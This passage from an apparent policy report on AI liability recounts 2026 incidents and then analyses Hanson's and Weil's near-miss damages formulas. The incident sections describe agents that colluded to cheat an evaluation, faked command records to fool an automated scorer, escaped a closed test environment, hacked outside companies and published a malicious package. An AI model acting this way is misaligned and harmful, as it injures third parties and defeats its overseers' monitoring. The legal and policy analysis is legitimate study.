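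The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face's own investigators had inferred that the intruder wanted solutions to the tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The first explanation has better support because Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning as well as the traces they left behind. On either account, the agents were not seeking power for its own sake. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not actually check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the break-in could not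 have improved any agent's score.

Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorisation. Others called the attack unethical and left the board.

From 13 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own networks. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers and accessed confidential login details. A security alert that day led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests, and on 20 July its investigators linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was responsible. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the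 agents got into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face, the main victim, had to rebuild the affected machines, replace login details and bring in outside forensic specialists. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders gained access to a limited set of internal datasets, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. The only customer content the intruders opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with cybersecurity tests. Another victim was a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, where an agent took control of part of the customer's application and used it as a base for later attacks.

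Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for its losses. Instead of suing, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cybersecurity research. OpenAI had not publicly agreed when Jacobs's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reported the request. The sum does not measure the damage, because Delangue was asking for a contribution to the whole field's defences. One of the few recorded costs is the roughly $400,000 of OpenAI credits that the independent investigators used to run AI models, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

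OpenAI's own losses were probably much larger. It paused part of the training of models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It bore these costs without losing a lawsuit, but the risk of them had not been enough to make it monitor the test.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Claude's task was to retrieve a flag from a fictional target, and it was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

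In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company's systems, took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In each of these runs, the model identified the company as real at some point but continued.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that checks such packages for malware. Claude obtained the company's login details and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026.

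In the third incident, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since Claude was doing its assigned task in what it mostly took to be a simulation. This is convincing for the unreleased model, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising a real company. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, for which the testers had deliberately given it internet access. A mistaken internet connection therefore can't explain this incident.

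The incidents disrupted Anthropic's work too. Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks* reports that the company suspended external cybersecurity testing for about a month and moved about 150 engineers to security work. The victims' losses are harder to establish. Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

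### What incident counts measure

If Anthropic had said nothing, those two organisations might never have known they had a claim. Developers hold most of the evidence about what their agents do, so the number of known incidents depends heavily on what developers look for and publish.

Outsiders uncovered one incident on a German wiki, DseWiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been using the site as another message board. When moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers who investigated took this as evidence that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down, but the company had not disclosed the incident.

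OpenAI responded that it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question, and that this year misalignment had begun to have new kinds of effects in the real world (full statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company announced a disclosure policy and six more incidents in mid-September. In one, from October 2025, a model that could not find the information it needed for a test uploaded a file to a public hosting service and then tried to cite it as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

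Even for a single company, the totals differ widely. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. If so, about two-thirds were unknown to the public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company itself reported these cases and that they are not 80 confirmed attacks. One might be a successful break-in and another only an agent that reached the internet. The investigations that Mills reported in September covered tens of thousands of security incidents. The totals vary largely because people are counting different things.

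OpenAI is probably less unusual than the lawsuit makes it look. Its spokesperson told CBS News that every major AI lab had identified the same problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the leading companies. A company that searches thoroughly for incidents and publishes what it finds will have a worse record than one that does neither.

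Public databases have the same difficulty and use broader definitions. The AI Incident Database, which compiles reports of harm involving AI, had reached incident number 939 by early 2025, before any of the break-ins described here. Its *OpenAI models* lists number 939 as a surveillance campaign linked to the Chinese state, which came to light when a developer allegedly used OpenAI's technology to debug the surveillance software. Number 898 concerns criminals who allegedly used stolen login details to gain access to AI services. Both are worth recording, but in neither did an AI system do something its user had not intended. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often that happens.

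Incident totals also become misleading as use grows. If companies run ten times as many agents and each is half as likely to cause harm, incidents rise fivefold even though the technology is safer. The Anthropic review is unusually informative because it gives the number of runs as well as the number of break-ins: six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that rate applies only to tests in which Claude was told to attack something, could have reached the internet and lacked its usual safeguards, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from a customer's agent booking flights.

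### The outages of November 2026

People suspect AI of causing some accidents without good evidence. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. In the same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

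AI may have contributed indirectly to the National Security Agency's outage. It has found many flaws in existing software, and organisations are rushing to fix them, which can cause new failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to this kind of repair work.

The fact that an accident would not have happened without AI is a weak basis for blaming the AI's developer. Suppose a bank's systems fail because its engineers install a faulty fix for a flaw that AI discovered. The outage would not have happened when it did without the AI, but the AI did its job correctly and the engineers made the mistake. Testing the fix for longer would have protected customers, and that precaution has nothing to do with keeping AI under control. An incident database with a loose definition of an AI incident might still include the outage.

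The lack of evidence doesn't rule out AI as a cause. Two of Anthropic's victims had no evidence of a break-in until Anthropic contacted them. But a plaintiff would have to prove the connection, and an unusual number of failures in one week does not prove what caused any of them.

### Which events were near misses

The events of 2026 meet the four conditions for a near miss to very different degrees.

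| Event | Victim outside the developer | Traceable cause | Collectable loss | Could have gone much further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face and a Modal customer | Yes | Repair costs, if the law covers them | Probably |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's own computers | None known | Yes | None | Probably |
| Claude's attack on the company with the same name | Yes | Yes, after Anthropic disclosed it | Probably small | Doubtful |
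| Claude's malicious package | A security company, and perhaps owners of other systems | Yes, after Anthropic disclosed it | Probably small | Possibly |
| Agents on the German wiki | The wiki | Probably | Little beyond moderators' time | Doubtful |
| November outages | Many customers and passengers | Not to AI, on present evidence | Not from an AI developer | Unknown |

The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest candidate for an intermediate AI disaster. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents gained permission to change some of the company's code repositories, though Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes. Malicious changes could have spread far beyond the platform, because other organisations download software and models from it.

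OpenAI could answer that the agents had no reason to make any, because they were trying to pass a test, much as the AI system in Weil's clinical trial might have been trying only to fill the trial's places. But by the company's own account, some agents had stopped working on their assigned tasks and were collecting login details and access that might be useful to the group later. This weakens the defence, because an AI with more ambitious goals would need the same things.

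The attack does fairly well on Weil's elasticity test, because better monitoring and stronger isolation would probably have protected Hugging Face and reduced the larger risk too. OpenAI also found that models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the evaluation when they had the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That precaution would have helped Hugging Face greatly, but it may do less to reduce the larger risk, because instructions that restrain a model trying to pass a test might have no effect on one that was concealing its goals.

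The intrusion into OpenAI's computers was arguably more dangerous than the attack on Hugging Face, since an AI trying to escape its developer's control would have good reason to seize the developer's machines. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data or its products. Nobody could bring a near-miss claim over it without an injured outsider. Hugging Face's owners may have a claim over the clean-up there, but only because the agents happened to attack another company first.

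Anthropic's cases meet the elasticity test less well. Closing the internet connection would have protected all three organisations, but OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that its staff believed they had closed. Training Claude to stop when it might be attacking a real system would address the more general problem. The malicious package is the most worrying of the three incidents because its effects depended on who installed it. Claude had no information about the security company, and the package reached 15 systems in an hour. It could have reached many more if the registry's defences had not removed it.

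### Failures that nobody hid

The agents in these cases did little to conceal themselves from people. They discussed their plans on a message board and in written reasoning that investigators could later read. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the OpenAI investigation, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, and developed a way to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained such falsifications. Those were small, easily noticed tests, but the same technique would be useful to an AI that did want to mislead its overseers.

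The break-ins therefore support a limited version of the second premise. Agents can do unintended harm to outsiders before any decisive failure, even if their developer has not released them. Smaller incidents also preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Agents were leaving notes and reaching the internet weeks before they broke into anything, and people saw some of those signs but did not understand them.

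The most dangerous failures may still be hard to notice. Someone who expects every misaligned AI to be clumsy and someone who expects the capable ones to wait could both have predicted what happened in July, because both expect clumsy systems to get caught. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. A patient misaligned AI that found the message board would have had good reason to call the attack unethical and leave, and its transcript might have looked just like those of the agents that did so.

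## Damages for near misses: the proposals of Hanson and Weil

If a court made OpenAI pay for Hugging Face's repairs, OpenAI would still owe nothing for the worse outcomes its agents risked. Hanson and Weil have each proposed a formula for adding damages for such risks. Both formulas extend an older argument about wrongdoers who don't always get caught.

### Charging for harm that escapes liability

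Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If an injurer causes harm *h* and has probability *r* of having to pay for it, the total award should be *h/r*, of which *h* covers the victim's loss and the rest is punitive.

Suppose a developer's agents break into ten companies and do $2 million of damage to each, but only two of the companies find out. Because the developer pays in only 20% of cases, each of the two should receive $10 million, made up of $2 million for its loss and $8 million in punitive damages. The developer then pays $20 million, which equals the total harm. The two companies that Anthropic managed to reach after Claude's attacks hadn't noticed them, so undetected break-ins are a real possibility.

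If a catastrophe would leave no court able to judge it, the probability that the developer pays is zero, and damages of *h/0* are undefined. Hanson and Weil would therefore charge the developer for the risk of that catastrophe after a smaller accident. To set the right amount, a court would need to know how much catastrophic risk the developer took and how likely the smaller accident was.

### Hanson's checklist

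Hanson would spare courts both estimates. The formula in *Foom Liability* is:

*D = (M + H) × F^k*

*D* is the total damages and *H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose the other two amounts in advance: *M*, a fixed sum added in every case, and *F*, a multiplier greater than one. The exponent *k* is the number of aggravating conditions, out of a list of eight, that contributed to the harm. (Hanson calls it *N*, a letter that Weil uses for something else.)

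If the victims lose $10 million, *M* is $1 million, and *F* is 3, the developer owes $11 million when none of the conditions is present, $11 million × 3⁵ (about $2.7 billion) when five are, and about $72 billion when all eight are.

The fixed sum, *M*, matters most when the damage is slight. An accident that caused only $10,000 of damage but met five conditions would lead to an award of about $245 million, compared with $2.4 million without *M*. The fixed sum suits cases like that of Filan's farmer, who loses some crops to a nuclear bomb that almost explodes.

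Hanson wanted a policy that people could accept however dangerous they thought AI was. They could agree on the formula first and then argue only over *M* and *F*. Yudkowsky, who is far more worried than Hanson, responded that the scheme might help if governments enforced it worldwide.

Applying the conditions is harder than counting to eight, as the attack on Hugging Face shows.

| Hanson's condition | Did it contribute to the attack? |
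|---|---|
| The AI was improving itself | No sign of it |
| It was an agent | Yes |
| It could do a wide range of tasks | Yes |
| It deceived intentionally | Arguable: the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer |
| Its owners monitored it negligently | Arguable: OpenAI ran the test without monitoring software it used elsewhere |
| Its values changed greatly | Arguable: some agents abandoned their assigned tasks |
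| It fought its owners for control of itself | Arguable: the agents broke out of a closed environment |
| It stole property from people other than its owners | Arguable: the agents used login details they found online |

Hugging Face has not published its losses. If they were $10 million, and *M* and *F* were as before, OpenAI would owe $99 million if a jury accepted only the two clear conditions and $24 billion if it also accepted all the arguable ones.

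Weil told Filan that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but doubted that the formula would limit it much, because many of its conditions are matters of degree. For instance, a system might be only partly self-improving. Weil also saw no good reason to weight all eight conditions equally, and found the formula fairly arbitrary overall.

Hanson made his proposal in 2023, before companies had put AI agents to work on a large scale. Acting as an agent and handling a wide range of tasks are now selling points for AI systems. If both contributed to an ordinary business accident, the developer would owe nine times the usual damages, even if the accident had nothing to do with a loss of control. That weakens Hanson's claim that the policy would cost little if the danger turned out to be small.

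The formula also has no term for the size or probability of the catastrophe, so a developer might pay far more or far less than its risk warranted, depending on the values lawmakers chose for *M* and *F*.

### Weil's formula

Weil starts from the catastrophe instead. Under the formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, each plaintiff receives punitive damages of:

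*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

*N* is the expected non-compensable harm, meaning the sum of each possible catastrophe's size multiplied by its probability. *CP* is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total compensable harm. The first fraction divides *N* among the victims in proportion to their injuries.

The second fraction adjusts for how closely each injury is related to the catastrophe. *EP* is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury. It is 1 if precautions that reduce the risk of the injury reduce the catastrophic risk just as much, and lower if they reduce it less. *EA* is the average elasticity across all compensable harms.

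Weil's example is a system that created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so *N* is $80 billion. Counting future generations would make *N* larger. But Weil told Filan that courts usually value a death at somewhat less than regulators do, largely because they don't count what the victim's life was worth to the victim, and that he would like to change this.

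Suppose two patients sue after Weil's imaginary clinical trial. The first fell ill because the AI system lied about the drug's dangers to get her to enrol. The second enrolled willingly but received too much of the drug because the system misread a dosage table. Training the system not to deceive people would have protected the first patient and reduced the larger risk, while better dosage data would have protected the second but done little to reduce it.

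| | Deceived patient | Overdosed patient |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages (*CP*) | $3 million | $1 million |
| Share of the total (*CP/CT*) | 75% | 25% |
| Elasticity (*EP*) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Relative elasticity (*EP/EA*) | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Punitive damages (*S*) | $75 billion | $5 billion |

The formula divides *N* correctly only if the average elasticity is weighted by harm. Here the weighted average is 0.8, because the injury with an elasticity of 1 was three times as large as the one with an elasticity of 0.2. With a simple average of 0.6, the two awards would add up to about $107 billion instead of $80 billion.

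A patient with a $3 million injury and a $75 billion claim would probably settle for a small fraction of that claim rather than risk losing at trial. Hanson would give the excess over the actual harm to a much more diffuse recipient than the victims, and Weil suggests putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. Either proposal would prevent a windfall for victims but make a small settlement more likely. If the patient could keep only 1% of her award, or $750 million, the developer could offer her $1 billion to drop the case, saving itself $74 billion. A statute would have to restrict such settlements, perhaps by requiring the fund's consent.

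### The chance of the smaller accident

The patients' awards add up to *N*, but the developer pays only if the trial goes wrong. Let *q* be the probability that this happens or, more generally, that a system causes any compensable harm. Whether developers pay enough under the scheme depends on whether *CT* takes *q* into account.

Weil defines *CT* as the total *expected* compensable harm. If the accident has probability *q* and would do harm *C*, the expected harm is *qC*. The victims' losses add up to *C*, so their shares of *CT* add up to *C/(qC)*, or *1/q*, and their punitive damages total *N/q*. Before the accident, the developer expects to pay *q × N/q = N* in punitive damages. This is Polinsky and Shavell's rule, with *q* as the probability that the developer pays.

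Later in the same post, however, Weil says that estimating *CT* means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. The reasoning is that people will withdraw the system after it fails, so it will do no more harm. *CT* then equals *C*, the awards total *N*, and the developer expects to pay only *qN*.

If *N* is $80 billion and *q* is 5%, the difference is large.

| | *CT* is expected harm | *CT* is harm done |
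|---|---|---|
| Total punitive damages after an accident | $1.6 trillion | $80 billion |
| Developer's expected payment, if it can pay any amount | $80 billion | $4 billion |
| Developer's expected payment, if it can pay at most $500 billion | $25 billion | $4 billion |

Weil's other writings don't settle which is right. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil imagines 100 patients who each suffer $100,000 of harm in a trial that carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion, and each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages, so the awards total exactly *N*. Weil doesn't say how likely the trial was to harm the patients. If the chance was 5%, the developer would have expected to pay only $100 million for a $2 billion risk. To charge for the whole risk, the court would have to award each patient $400 million.

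In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil says that with 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the maximum insurable amount. With only ten, they could cover much less. This is true only if each award is larger when accidents are rarer, as it is when the court divides by *q*.

The purpose of the scheme also favours dividing by *q*. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) wants to "pull forward" the liability that developers would expect from catastrophes if anyone could collect it. To achieve this, developers must expect to pay *N*, but without the division they would expect to pay only a twentieth of it.

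The elasticities are another reason to include harms that might have happened but didn't. Suppose the overdosed patient is the only victim. If *CT* and *EA* include only harm that occurred, her injury is the whole total and its elasticity is the average. Both fractions equal one, so she receives the full $80 billion for an accident with little connection to the catastrophe. If the average also includes the deception the system might have committed, her injury counts for less.

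Even then, the formula uses only relative elasticities. If every accident a system might cause had an elasticity of 0.2, the second fraction would still average one and the developer would owe all of *N*. This result conflicts with Weil's online comment that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the best precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk.

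The jury must also estimate *q*, and dividing by it reverses the usual arguments in court. A developer would normally argue that an accident was a freak event. With this formula, persuading the jury that *q* was 1% instead of 5% would raise the total from $1.6 trillion to $8 trillion. The developer's lawyers would do better to argue that minor accidents were common and catastrophe very unlikely.

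Hanson's formula doesn't depend on *q*. To reach $1.6 trillion in the example with five conditions, lawmakers would have had to set *F* at about 10.8 instead of 3.

### What a developer could pay

No insurer would cover an award of $1.6 trillion. Weil estimates the limit on current policies at about $10 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses about $20 billion as an amount insurers could feasibly cover fully or almost fully.

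A leading developer could be worth far more than that. If investors valued one at $1.75 trillion, its shareholders would have much more to lose than an insurance policy would pay. But a court could not collect the company's whole market value, which depends on future sales of AI. The shares would probably fall sharply if a court found that the AI had risked a catastrophe, and lenders might also have claims on the company's assets. The $500 billion in the example is a guess at what victims might collect from a company of that size.

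If a developer can pay at most *L*, an award of *N/q* charges for the whole risk only if *N* is at most *qL*. The table shows the highest extinction risk the scheme could fully charge for, assuming a 5% chance of an accident and a value of $10 million per life.

| Most the developer can pay | Highest extinction risk charged in full |
|---|---|
| $10 billion (Weil's estimate of current insurance) | 1 in 160 million |
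| $20 billion (the higher insurance estimate) | 1 in 80 million |
| $500 billion | 1 in 3.2 million |
| $1 trillion (the limit in Weil's original paper) | 1 in 1.6 million |
| $1.75 trillion (the hypothetical company's entire market value) | 1 in 910,000 |

Many people who worry about extinction from AI think the risk is much higher than one in a million. If they are right about even one system, its developer would owe everything it could pay after any qualifying accident.

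This also means that a developer facing the maximum award gains nothing by becoming somewhat safer. If the developer in the $500 billion example halved the catastrophic risk without changing the chance of a smaller accident, the award would fall from $1.6 trillion to $800 billion, but the developer would still pay $500 billion. The scheme might deter it from releasing the system at all, but would give it no reason to halve the risk if it released the system anyway.

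An example adapted from Ramakrishnan shows how this affects the choice of precautions. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The basic one costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, the advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and the comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The comprehensive programme is best for society because it reduces expected harm from $4 billion to $200 million.

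The next table gives the developer's expected cost under strict liability, in millions of dollars. This cost includes the programme, the loss of the company's assets in a catastrophe and any near-miss damages. The calculation assumes that no programme changes the chance of a near miss.

| Programme | No near-miss damages | *q* = 50%, award *N/q* | *q* = 5%, award *N/q* | *q* = 5%, award *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
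| None | 100 | 2,600 | 350 | 300 |
| Basic | **60** | 2,060 | **310** | 160 |
| Advanced | 75 | 1,075 | 325 | **125** |
| Comprehensive | 205 | **405** | 405 | 215 |

The lowest figure in each column is in bold. Without near-miss damages, the developer chooses the basic programme. If near misses have a 50% chance, awards of *N/q* lead it to choose the comprehensive one, as society would want. If they have only a 5% chance, it chooses the basic programme again. The award would then be $80 billion with no programme, $40 billion with the basic one and $20 billion with the advanced one, any of which would bankrupt the company. In this example, *q* must be about 7% or higher for the comprehensive programme to be the cheapest.

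When near misses are rare, the smaller award works better. With awards of *N*, the company would owe $4 billion without a programme, $2 billion with the basic one and $1 billion with the advanced one. These totals are too low, but they fall with the risk, and the company could pay any of them. Each improvement therefore saves it money, so it chooses the advanced programme.

Ramakrishnan uses the original example to defend a negligence rule, under which adopting the costlier programmes might let the developer escape liability altogether. The incentive to adopt them would exist even without near misses, but it depends on whether a court would recognise the extra precautions as reasonable care.

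Weil's insurance requirement could help by increasing what the developer can pay. The policy's coverage limit also affects *N*, because Weil would leave harms below the limit to ordinary compensation and include only larger ones in the punitive calculation. A developer with a $100 billion policy instead of a $10 billion one would therefore have a smaller *N* and more money to pay damages.

### Estimating the catastrophe

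*N* is by far the hardest term to estimate. Weil suggests listing the routes by which a system could cause a catastrophe and running two sets of tests for each. One set would estimate the probability that the system is capable of taking that route, and the other the probability that it would do so if capable. Multiplying the two probabilities by the harm gives the expected harm for that route. Adding up the expected harms gives a lower bound for *N*, since the testers will have missed some routes. The testers would also look for more general signs of danger, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown or colluding with other AI systems.

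In the interview with Filan, Weil imagined a system with two risks: a 0.01% chance that a million people would die, and a 0.0001% chance that everyone would. At $10 million a life, the first risk adds $1 billion to *N* and the second adds $80 billion. Nearly 99% of the total comes from the less likely outcome, which is also harder for researchers to test.

Suppose a system has a one-in-1,000 chance of being able to cause extinction and, if able, a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so. That again makes *N* $80 billion. To show with 95% confidence that a system misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 tests, researchers would need about 3,000 independent tests with no failures. That is feasible, but the results would be weak evidence about a system that behaves well only because it knows that people are testing it. If such a system's true chance of causing extinction when able were one in 100, *N*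 would be $800 billion.

Experts for the two sides could easily differ by much more than that. The developer's expert might put the extinction risk at one in a billion, which makes *N* $80 million, while the plaintiffs' expert might put it at one in 10,000, which makes *N* $8 trillion. Filan doubted that such a scheme could work when people disagree so much about AI. Weil replied that the jury would need to estimate only the risk that the people who trained and released one particular system should have recognised at the time, not the overall chance that AI causes human extinction.

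That question is narrower but not necessarily easier, because people who disagree about whether AI in general is likely to escape control will often disagree about a particular system for the same reasons. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct value, and would let the jury choose any estimate that a reasonable person could have reached.

### Hindsight

A jury would find it hard to ignore the accident in front of it. Suppose a careful developer would have estimated, before release, a 1% chance that its system was misaligned. Suppose also that a misaligned system has a 50% chance of causing an accident like this one, and an aligned system has a 0.5% chance. After such an accident, the chance that the system was misaligned is about 50%. If only misaligned systems can cause extinction, a jury that reasoned from the accident would set *N* about 50 times too high, at $4 trillion instead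 of $80 billion.

Weil would let testers use the accident to decide which routes to catastrophe to examine, but not to raise their estimates of how likely those routes were. The instruction is clear, but jurors may not be able to follow it, and neither may testers who know why they are running the tests.

The rule also weakens one of Weil's arguments for liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* argues that juries will be better placed than regulators to judge the risk, because by the time of a trial the system will have failed, and how it failed will be informative. But if the estimate must rest on what the developer knew or should have known before release, much of that information is irrelevant. In the interview with Filan, Weil said that a failure can still reveal what the developer ought to have known, so a jury may give it some weight, but not too much. One clear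 advantage of lawsuits is that plaintiffs can demand the developer's internal records.

If the court does not divide by *q*, hindsight would partly offset the mistake. In this example the chance of an accident is about 1%, so a developer facing an $80 billion award would expect to pay only $800 million. If hindsight inflated the award to $4 trillion, a developer with enough money would expect to pay about $40 billion, which is half the correct amount. However, no developer could pay a $4 trillion award.

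### Jury error and the alternative of a fee

Juries already award damages for things that nobody can measure. Weil gave Filan the example of pain and suffering. Jurors hear competing experts and then choose a figure, which a judge can overturn if no reasonable jury could have reached it.

Weil's condition that juries' errors should not lean in one direction is hard to meet when estimates differ by factors of ten. Juries that are equally likely to set *N* ten times too low or ten times too high would still award too much on average. If the correct award were $80 billion, they would award either $8 billion or $800 billion, for an average of $404 billion, about five times the correct amount. A developer that could pay no more than $500 billion would still pay $254 billion on average, more than three times the correct amount.

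Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts to improvise their estimates, which would vary widely and miss much of the available information. The resulting awards would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix, and some might decide it was safer to invest in good lawyers than in better safety. Trout also doubts that courts will easily find smaller harms related to the uninsurable ones.

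Weil's best reply is that other policies need the same estimate of risk. A regulator can't decide how strict to be without some idea of the risk, and must form it before anything has gone wrong. The regulator must also know which precautions work, whereas liability leaves the developer to work that out. Weil accepts that researchers have much to do before courts could apply the formula reliably, but thinks even a rough version would reduce the risk.

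A simpler formula might reduce the variation between juries. Filan suggested taking a year to find one that approximates Weil's results using quantities a jury can easily estimate, even if it was less accurate. Weil thought such a formula would be very valuable but did not think researchers knew enough yet to produce one. If they develop one, expert witnesses could present it to juries, or a statute could require juries to use it.

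Trout would replace the awards with a fee. Developers of the most powerful models would have to join a government insurance programme and pay the fee for each training run, based on the run's risk. Officials would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability in a regular survey.

Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout proposes paying respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The payment is highest for answers that prove more common than people predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most of the others to answer honestly then does best by answering honestly too, unless they have another reason to lie. A developer might lie to lower its own fee, so the government could ignore that developer's answers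 when setting the fee. Collusion could still defeat the method, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

A fee avoids the difficulty with *q*. For the one-in-a-million extinction risk, the developer would pay $80 billion before training, whether or not an accident followed, and would never face a $1.6 trillion award. A company that could pay $500 billion could afford the fee and would save $40 billion by halving the risk. But the survey would have to detect the improvement before the system existed. If the experts were too pessimistic, a developer whose system was safe would still have to pay, whereas under Weil's scheme it would probably never be sued.

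## Suing under the law as it stands

People can already sue AI companies without a new damages formula. In *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed an organisation that would find people whom AI had harmed in ordinary ways, choose the cases most likely to set useful precedents, and bring them in the most favourable courts. It could also pay an existing law firm to do this. The lawsuits would aim to make companies build procedures that can stop a release. They would not make developers pay for catastrophes that didn't happen.

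### Test cases and factory safety

Wentworth distrusts safety tests that carry no financial consequences. If a test shows that a new model is dangerous, he expects the company to hold some meetings, retrain the model until the warning disappears without fixing the cause, and release it under pressure from executives. After doing this several times and paying for the failures that followed, a company would eventually learn to hold a model back.

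Finding claimants matters because many injured people never sue. Suppose a company has 500 million users, and a flaw in its next model will seriously injure one in ten million of them. Each of the 50 victims could win $5 million, but if only five sue, the company expects to pay $25 million. If delaying the release to fix the flaw would cost $100 million, the company would not do it. If an organisation found 30 of the victims and gave them lawyers, the company would expect to pay $150 million, and the delay would be worth it.

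The idea came from Jason Crawford's history *How Factories Were Made Safe*. In the 19th century, an American worker who lost a hand in a machine had to prove the employer was negligent. The claim usually failed if a fellow worker had caused the accident, if the injured worker had also been careless, or if the danger was a known part of the job. From 1911 onward, most states replaced these rules with workers' compensation. Employers paid a fixed amount for injuries at work, whoever was at fault, and workers gave up the right to sue. Insurers charged more to employers with bad records, so lower premiums could cover the cost of safer machines.

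The evidence that workers' compensation saved lives is good but mixed. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated that US workplace deaths would be at least a fifth higher without it. But Price Fishback, an economic historian, found that deaths in coal mines rose after states made employers pay regardless of fault. Miners worked far apart underground, so supervising them could cost more than paying for their accidents. The history also supports legislation more than test cases, because legislatures made the change, although workers' growing success in lawsuits helped persuade employers to accept it.

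Wentworth's tentative list of early targets starts with a class action for people harmed by chatbots' false statements. Celebrities or politicians might sue the companies whose models produced fake images of them, and employers might sue over reports that their staff fabricated with a chatbot. In the last two examples, a user misused the model, so winning would set a stronger precedent because developers could no longer escape liability by blaming the user.

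None of these harms is a near miss, since a fabricated report is poor evidence about whether a model might escape its developer's control. Wentworth's plan doesn't require harms to be evidence of that risk, but it does require ordinary failures to be frequent enough that a company pays for several before it builds a truly dangerous system. The plan would have little effect on a company whose products rarely hurt anyone, however dangerous its research.

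Under a related proposal, a charity would pay for victims' lawsuits, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation does in disputes over internet freedom. The aim is to make AI a worse investment, so that investors and new companies stay away and large companies enter fewer markets.

Critics doubt that suing would be worth the money. Finding and pursuing a strong case against a company like Microsoft would probably cost millions of dollars, and the company could end it with a confidential settlement. Courts would usually award money and let the company carry on. The largest technology companies have survived billion-dollar lawsuits, so the threat of being sued might drive out only their smaller competitors. Companies might also publish less of their research.

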